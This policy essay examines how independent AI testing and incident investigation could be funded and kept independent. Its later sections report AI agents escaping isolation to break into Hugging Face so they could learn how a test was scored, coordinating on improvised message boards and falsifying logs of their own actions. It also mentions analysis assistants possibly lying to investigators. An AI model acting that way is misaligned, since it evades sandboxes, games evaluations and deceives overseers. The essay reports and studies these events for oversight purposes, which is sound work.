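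Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and American meat plants may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. These inspectors work for the government, and the plants can't remove them. Amodei's and Altman's pledges, however, are voluntary, so a developer could later narrow the access it gives.

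OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. They may also talk to the researchers responsible. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.

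Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives more of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR may decide what to investigate within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources.

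Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, praises the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary White House accord of September, and he notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says more embedded work will follow.

The agreement with Goodfire looks to him much like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests good motives, but a commercial evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to please that developer even if it charges no fee for the test.

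### Who decides what the public reads

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and have a limited time to point out errors and request redactions. It could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for adopting the recommendations, or its reasons for rejecting the important ones.

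These limits resemble terms that Amodei proposed, under which a developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Commercial sensitivity is the hardest of these to define, since news that a model is unsafe can damage sales. The ban on removing unfavourable findings prevents the most obvious abuse, but a developer could still redact the evidence for a finding, and readers would then have to trust the evaluator.

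Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake reported as fact, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that may exist only in employees' memories.

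METR accepted a different compromise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR did not need their approval for the report itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers therefore know that some context is missing but cannot tell which conclusions depend on it.

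An exit clause would be a much stronger concession to developers. It would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they want guarantees that developers cannot block findings. Suppose ten companies are assessed and five have serious problems. If four of those five use the exit clause, the public sees six reports, only one of them bad. A careful reader would notice the four missing reports and suspect serious problems at those companies, but a casual reader would conclude that such problems are rare.

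### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from a developer's employees, so their access depends partly on whether those employees feel free to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that work.

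OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

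The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

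Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI's statements do not specify the further breach. If the researchers leaked confidential information, developers have a legitimate reason to control what their staff tell embedded evaluators, and need clear written rules about it. If OpenAI punished them for cooperating with METR, the case shows that a developer can restrict an evaluator's access without changing its contract.

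Whichever account is true, colleagues may also become more cautious unless they know exactly what the offence was. Balesni said in a post that CNBC quoted that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He had a reason to present OpenAI in a bad light, and no survey of its staff is available to check this. He also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators that signed agreements in November.

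### When someone else pays

A tester that takes no money from developers can still face other pressures. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry about catastrophes caused by AI. An evaluator whose donors expect to hear about danger might exaggerate it. This is a reason to check who funded a report and how the evaluator reached its conclusions, but it isn't evidence that any particular finding is wrong.

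A government may have preferences too. It may want its AI industry to succeed, use the models itself, or need to defend an earlier decision not to regulate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how such pressures could reach a public tester. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials also said that it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

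The halt in publication is better established than the request to report to the White House, since members of Congress had begun asking about the halt in August. The claim about the request relies on the two former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions. The request may have come after the reports stopped, in which case it can't explain why they did. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding. Critics fear it could alter findings to please the technology industry, while supporters hope closer contact with the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

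Critics of the centre also have reason to worry about its leadership. In April the government appointed a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since been acting director. A director whom politicians can remove that quickly takes a large personal risk by publishing something they dislike.

AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the government will also show its framework for reviewing the security risks of advanced models before release only to participating companies. Some secrecy may be justified, because a list of dangerous abilities and the tests for them could help attackers. But without even a general account of the standard, outsiders cannot judge whether the government applied it evenly.

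Public testers can publish their data, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does with its car crash tests. Access is easier for that agency because anyone can buy a car, while a closed AI model stays on its developer's computers. A state tester without a legal right of access still needs the developer's goodwill, even though the developer pays it nothing.

Public funding frees a tester from depending on the developer for income, but the tester then depends on the government if a minister can cancel the grant after an awkward report. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes legally insulating public institutes from developers, and that protection would need to cover ministers as well. A legislature could protect publicly funded testers from both by fixing their budget for several years, giving their director a set term, granting them a right of access, and requiring them to publish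 by a deadline with redactions only for listed reasons. It could also pay several outside testers and assign the work by lot, so that no official picks a sympathetic one.

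## Ways to pay for testing, and what is spent now

Premise 3 is that public money would yield more findings, and better ones. Whether it does depends partly on how the money reaches the testers, because whoever hands it out often decides what they test and who sees the results. A government can employ testers, pay outsiders or make developers pay. The main options divide these powers in different ways:

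| Method | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, by hiring staff | The government |
| Research grant | Usually taxpayers | A review panel | The researcher |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Usually the tester |
| Commissioned test | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, unless the contract says otherwise |
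| Bounty | Usually the developer | Nobody, since anyone may try | Usually the sponsor until it fixes the flaw |
| Pooled fund or levy | Developers jointly | The fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Audit required by law | The developer | The developer | Depends on the law |
| State-licensed verifier | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The verifier, which reports to the government |

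### Testers on the government payroll

Access to unreleased models is often brief, and a standing institute can begin work as soon as a model arrives. Under the American executive order of June 2026, developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, 2026), which is too little time for a funder to run a grant competition.

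Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that American officials might do the main safety assessments instead of certifying private firms to do them. Private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to check, but only about five companies build the most advanced models. Officials also have no client to please and can work more easily with classified information. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so a mix of public and private assessors may be reasonable.

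If an institute has too few staff, developers may be able to release models before it has reviewed them. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. He says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. If the agency needed a month for each model and could handle only one at a time, it would finish two reviews within 60 days. If three developers submitted models in the same week, the third model could be released unreviewed.

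The US testing centre, CAISI, gets $10m a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. A 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates that a much stronger version would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run. It would need a very secure computing facility, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign governments might try to steal.

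A bill that House Republicans hope to pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 would give the centre $100m a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That is ten times the present budget, but the $300m total is less than the memo's lowest estimate, $356m, for setting up the stronger centre and running it for three years. Borrowing the Energy Department's computers at first, as the memo suggests, could narrow the gap. More money would not by itself make the centre resume publishing its research.

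### Grants, donations and contracts

The proposal is for governments to pay independent testers, but several have spent their money on their own institutes instead. The Paris Peace Forum reports that the testing institutes of Germany, Japan and the United States fund no outside research. Britain does more for outsiders through its public grants for AI safety, which are among the most developed anywhere, and several of its schemes accept applicants from abroad.

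Grants usually leave researchers free to publish, but funders influence what they propose to study. Researchers who study AI and hacking told the forum that funders tended to design programmes for one field or the other. Reviewers found some of their work too applied for a research grant and too immature for a grant to put it into practice, so researchers fitted their plans to the available money instead of the gaps they considered most serious.

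Competing for grants also takes testers' time. The forum notes that when few applicants succeed, the total effort spent applying can be worth nearly as much as the grants. For example, if 100 teams each spent $20,000 of staff time applying to a $2m fund, the applications would cost as much as the fund paid out.

Donors can support work that fits no ministry's programme, but their funding can end suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30m to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund closed and its grantees lost their support. Most of the large donors in this field are in the United States and Britain, and the forum found no other funder ready to take over when one withdraws.

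Philanthropy also pays for work that governments need. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to develop tests of AI manipulation for the EU AI Office. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for related tests. The Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the most capable models in August 2026, but Founders Pledge said it lacked the capacity to use them fully. This saves the EU money but lets private donors influence which of a regulator's duties get attention first.

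The EU could instead commission the same tests itself. It would choose the tester and the question, and could require publication in the contract. A private buyer has the same powers but often less reason to publish. Any buyer can only order tests for problems that someone has thought of, so commissioned tests work best for repeated checks of known dangers. Testers who want another contract also have a reason to please the buyer.

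### Bounties for flaws

A bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw that meets the sponsor's rules. The sponsor pays only for results and can get help from people it would never have thought to hire. Governments can offer bounties too, as the European Commission did for open-source software after Heartbleed.

With a bounty, the tester bears the risk of finding nothing. If a search takes $5,000 worth of her time and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the reward has to be more than $50,000 to make the search worthwhile, or higher still if someone else might report the flaw first. Small bounties will therefore mostly attract searches for flaws that are easy to find.

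A bounty pays nothing for a careful search that finds no problem, although that result could help a hospital decide whether to use the system. Harmful behaviour is also harder to set a bounty for than a security hole, because the sponsor and the tester may disagree about whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a flaw. A developer that writes the rules can exclude subjects it doesn't want examined. A public sponsor could include them, but it would still need experts to check the reports.

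### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the testers, so that no tester depended on a contract from the company it was testing. The plan shares the Gujarat trial's central payment but has no equivalent of its random assignment or back-checks.

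Their model is the German inspection body TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boiler owners had more reason to join than AI companies do, because each paid largely for the safety of his own boiler and could be left without inspections if he stayed out. An AI company that stays out of the fund can still read whatever the fund publishes about flaws that its own models may share.

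There has already been a small voluntary fund of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several donors to create the AI Safety Fund, which had a little over $10m in initial commitments in 2023. Koivula and Tlaie want about that much or more from each company. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and take $19bn to $100bn as the range for the top companies:

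0.0005 × $19bn = $9.5m

0.0005 × $100bn = $50m

They round this to $10m–$50m and compare it with the average fee an S&P 500 company pays its financial auditors.

Capital spending has since risen a lot. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725bn that year. At the same rate, the four would contribute

0.0005 × $725bn ≈ $363m

or about $91m each on average. The total is more than 36 times CAISSI's budget. Not all of this spending is for developing general-purpose AI, but if only half of it counted, the fund would still receive about $181m a year.

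The companies could therefore pay for a large increase in testing at a much lower rate. A contribution of about 0.014% of the $725bn would raise $100m, as much as the House bill would give CAISSI each year. The fund also need not grow as fast as data-centre construction, because building twice as many data centres does not double the number of models that need testing.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy because a developer that rents its computing power would owe very little, while a cloud company that builds data centres for other people's models might owe a lot. A fairer levy would count rent and salaries as well. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most advanced AI models, already contains a suitable definition of spending, which covers money spent on developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, whether or not a company's accounts treat it as capital.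 The bill uses this figure to decide which companies have to follow its rules, but a government could also use it to calculate a levy.

The plan's bigger weakness is that it is voluntary. A company could stop paying after a bad report, and the rest would have to pay more or fund fewer tests. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Legally required fees, which Kalkar and colleagues favour, would remove the threat of withdrawal. Developers would then pay for the tests instead of taxpayers, but the government would have to collect the fees and protect the fund from political interference.

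### Laws that make developers buy tests

A government can also increase testing without paying for it. Illinois took this approach with SB 315, its law on yearly audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar duty across the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duty, each of which includes the ones before it:

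| Type of developer | Threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

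The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. Khan objects to a similar idea from OpenAI because such an audit tests compliance with a document the company wrote. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by having the government set minimum requirements for the plan. It also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer would still choose its auditor, as in Illinois. The public would get a redacted copy of the report.

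Khan also doubts that enough people are able to do the audits. A law that makes every large developer buy one could bring new firms into the field, but if it takes effect before those firms have the skills, developers may buy cheap, superficial reports. A legal duty to buy an audit had this result in Gujarat.

A licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe were good enough, as well as whether the developer had kept its promises. In the Washington Examiner, Hadfield, who helped develop this model, compares it to a crash test. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes the model, wants verifiers to compete on their methods and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice.

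Competition could instead reward leniency, since each very large developer would hire its own verifier. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier checked turns out to lack adequate protection. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

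A verifier with a lot of future business would then have a strong reason to be strict. It might also recommend every possible fix, so it could later claim it had warned of whatever went wrong. Officials can punish a bad verifier before a disaster only if they can tell that a model is badly protected. To tell, they would probably need competent testers of their own, so licensing private verifiers does not remove the need for a well-funded public institute. The bill would also have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

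The FRONTIER Act had not passed by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

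Much of the disagreement is about state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers of the most advanced models, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as a target. The bill could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. Khan warns that if Congress displaces state rules before the federal system works, there may be a period with neither. Under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, states could keep more protective laws. She had not published a text when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) appeared a week later.

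Hadfield wrote in June that states from California to Connecticut were also advancing the use of verifiers through bills, studies and pilots. Some of these efforts would create voluntary markets for checks on everyday risks, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. A voluntary scheme will mainly attract developers that expect to pass, so it may reveal little about the worst products.

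### What is spent now

Nobody publishes a total for independent AI testing. The available figures cover different periods and often include other kinds of safety work:

| Source of money | Amount | Date and kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | $10m | Annual budget, 2026 | Government testing and standards |
| AI Security Institute, UK | About $80m | Annual budget, implied by the Associated Press comparison | Government testing and research |
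| Canadian AI safety institute | C$27m | Research programme of an institute launched in 2024 | AI safety research |
| Italy | Up to €1bn | Earmarked in a 2025 law | Venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Initial commitments, 2023 | Research grants from companies and donors |
| Coefficient Giving | About $330m | Cumulative grants by 2023 | Work on AI risk |
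| Coefficient Giving | About $40m | Expected from a 2025 call for proposals | Technical AI safety research |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50m | Money directed to grantees in 2025 | Reducing AI risk |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100m | Five-year pledge, 2026 to 2031 | Technology and security, including AI threats to infrastructure |
| Founders Pledge | $763,000 | Three grants, first half of 2026 | AI evaluation |

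These sums can't be meaningfully added together. Italy's €1bn, by far the largest, pays for investment in companies and no independent testing. The Hewlett pledge covers five years and a broader subject. In July 2026, the European Commission announced its own capacity for testing AI models, but when the Paris Peace Forum wrote, it was unclear whether any of the accompanying money would support independent research.

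The forum also says that for every $400 the world invests each year in making AI more capable, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to research on AI safety and security. The $1 leaves out spending by government institutes and whatever developers spend on their own safety work, and it includes research that involves no testing of actual products. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much society spends on testing AI compared with building it.

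The forum's ratio of 400 to one also doesn't match its own figures. It puts the philanthropic money at around $200m a year and the investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, but 400 times $200m is only $80bn. If the investment were $725bn, the planned capital spending of four companies, the ratio would be more than 3,600 to one. Even an accurate ratio could not show how much testing is enough, because that depends on the value of an additional test, not on the cost of data centres.

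### Staff, computing power and time

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a stronger American centre calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. Khan thinks the cost of hiring them would be a tighter limit than ordinary computing power, because they could earn more in industry. If budgets rise much faster than the supply of experts, some of the extra money will only raise salaries or move people between testing organisations.

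Many of the best candidates will have worked for the developers they would be testing, and may want to return. Khan accepts that this is almost unavoidable and wants rules to keep them out of decisions in which they have an interest, with a waiting period before they move between the institute and a developer. Strict rules would protect the institute's independence but could make it harder to recruit. Training new testers would help more, but only after some years.

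Sources agree less about how much computing power testing needs. Khan points out that running a finished model costs much less than training one, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. But the Paris Peace Forum says realistic tests of hacking ability now need a lot of computing power, and that models keep performing better as testers spend more on running them. A tester with a small budget might therefore report that a model can't do something when it could have succeeded with more attempts.

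These claims are compatible because tests differ in cost. Checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is cheap, but letting an AI agent spend days attacking a simulated company network may not be. A small grant can pay for many tests of the first kind. A public institute could buy computing power once for the second kind and let outside testers share it, as long as someone other than the developers decides who gets to use it.

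Slow grants are a problem mainly for testing particular models, because developers may replace a model before the money arrives. A funder could pay a team to be available for a year or two and let it choose which new models to test as they appear. This would suit urgent work better, but the funder would have to trust the team's judgement, since nobody could review each test in advance. Annual grants still make sense for developing methods that should outlast any one model.

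### Whether more money brings better findings

There is little direct evidence for premise 3. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received more money and reported far more flaws, but it also received far more attention. No one has done an equivalent study of AI testing budgets. Britain's institute has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, but their budgets don't show how many useful findings each produces.

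According to Founders Pledge, its grantee FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini models would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. This shows that an outside tester can change a widely used product, though Founders Pledge has a reason to present its grantee favourably. FAR.AI also made the discovery before it received the $500,000 grant, which paid for further tests whose value is not yet known.

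More money could plausibly improve the quality of tests as well as their number. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight and overlook a serious mistake along the way. Examining every step takes more work and therefore costs more. But a tester could also spend a larger budget on more of the same superficial tests, which would make the report longer but no more informative.

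Spending small sums on shared testing methods seems worthwhile. Two testers can get different scores for the same model on the same test because neither recorded the exact conditions. The EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members, created a common format for recording results, and the American testing centre has adopted it. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public website for comparing results. Nobody has measured how many errors this will prevent, but many testers can use the same format at almost no extra cost.

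Research cited by the Paris Peace Forum found that funding for specific themes changes what researchers study only gradually, and by about as much as general funding does. New money also tends to strengthen existing networks of collaborators. Governments that want tests of neglected products or languages may therefore have to commission them directly.

A funder could test premise 3 fairly cheaply by giving grants to a randomly chosen half of a group of competent applicants and comparing the two groups' work after two years. The Volkswagen Foundation has already awarded some research grants by lottery. To measure usefulness, the funder could have experts judge the findings without knowing which teams had won grants, and count how many findings led a developer or regulator to change something. Both groups would need similar access to the models, since otherwise differences in their work might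 be due to developers' goodwill instead of money.

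## Investigating incidents and coordinating fixes

Incident investigators can't plan their work months ahead as testers can, because they have to start within days of an unexpected event. This makes it hard to earn a living from investigations alone. Suppose serious AI incidents happen at random, two a year on average. In about one year in seven, a team paid per investigation would have no work, and in another one in seven it would have four or more cases. Its best people would probably leave for steadier jobs. A funder could instead pay the team to be ready and have it run ordinary tests in quiet periods.

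The parties that might pay for an investigation are also badly placed to commission one. The company whose system failed holds the records, but it has the most to lose from a frank account of the failure. The victim wants to know what happened but can usually examine only its own computers. Other developers could learn from the failure, but they have no need to pay if the findings will become public anyway.

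Companies do hire private investigators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts, who it says were retained to assist its lawyers. However good its work, a firm hired this way reports to its client, who decides what the public hears.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that each work through a long task on their own) and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some got round both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its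 agents were responsible until 20 July.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research for an outside investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. As usual, METR charged no fee but used the company's models for free, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. A public investigator might have to pay for that use. For CAISSI, the American testing centre, it would take 4% of the $10m annual budget, not counting wages.

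METR had already set out the access that a thorough investigation needs, as The Decoder reported. It got only some of this at OpenAI:

| Access METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of activity on the agents' message board, by METR's estimate |
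| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None described, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain it, but it prevented the investigators from putting the model back in a similar situation to see what it would do.

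The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the records OpenAI gave them. To find out how much was missing, METR tried to trace a random sample of the agents' messages to the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, it could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided a much fuller set, from which METR learned that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public would probably not have learned this from METR.

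Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its AI assistants made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the assistants had lied. A rival company's model would have been more neutral, but OpenAI would have had to show its confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises would avoid both problems, if it were good enough to do the analysis.

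### Two accounts of the same incident

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from the months before the attack to the company's response, while METR's 91-page report concentrates on how the agents reasoned and worked together between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's report includes almost none of the agents' messages and omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave them, which METR describes only in outline.

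OpenAI was fairly open about its mistakes. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's openness counts against the assumption that a developer will always hide damaging details.

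But no outsider has confirmed that OpenAI listed every warning it missed. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but METR had no mandate to test that claim.

METR's main contribution was to explain the agents' motives. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test, which suggested that the agents wanted the answers, but they could already produce those. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack. Removing impossible tasks might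 have helped more, since agents usually began looking for ways to cheat because a task was impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

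METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually direct evidence for premise 2, because METR felt pressure to keep developers willing to cooperate even though it took no fee.

### One flaw, many developers

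An investigation at one company may find a flaw that other companies' systems share. METR notes, for instance, that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Whoever finds such a flaw has to work out which other companies have it, tell them, and persuade them to agree on when to make it public. If one developer announces its fix early, attackers may try the same flaw on the other companies' systems.

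Coordinating a fix is easier when the flaw is in a single company's software. After OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a program made by JFrog, a software company, OpenAI told JFrog, and the two worked together to check the patches. No single supplier can fix a harmful tendency that appears in several developers' models.

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report form and a coordination centre for AI flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and introduced a new form. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form run by MITRE, an American non-profit. Some systems accept only reports of security holes, so a researcher with evidence of harmful advice may not know where to send it. The survey also found little evidence that developers pass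 reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who finds one flaw in five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form and can send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. Only six fields are required. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, so anyone who answers yes to the third question gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through FLARE-AI.

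There is little evidence yet of how well this works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. The team left it to later research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, and several organisations have promised to receive reports, but none of this obliges developers to fix the flaws reported.

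People also have to do most of the coordination after a form is submitted, including confirming that the flaw is real, testing which other models have it, and chasing developers that don't reply. This work requires paid staff, and developers benefit from it whether or not they contribute. The argument for public money is therefore stronger for a staffed coordination centre than for the form, which is already free to use.

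### Public precedents

Software has had such a centre since 1988, when an early computer worm spread across much of the internet. The American defence department responded by funding what is now the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes reports about any company's products and helps the affected companies coordinate fixes. It has begun to handle AI flaws too, although Longpre and colleagues think the AI field has yet to make full use of it. A government could pay to expand this centre instead of founding another, but its staff would have to learn to judge harmful behaviour by AI systems as well as security holes.

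The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue solves a smaller problem. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that developers, customers and researchers can tell when they are discussing the same one. MITRE runs the catalogue with American government money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and the government extended it at the last moment for 11 months. The catalogue has outlasted that extension, since one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 later got a CVE number. But the scare showed that a service used across the software industry could depend on one contract with one government. A centre for AI flaws would be safer with several funders, or at least a budget fixed for several years.

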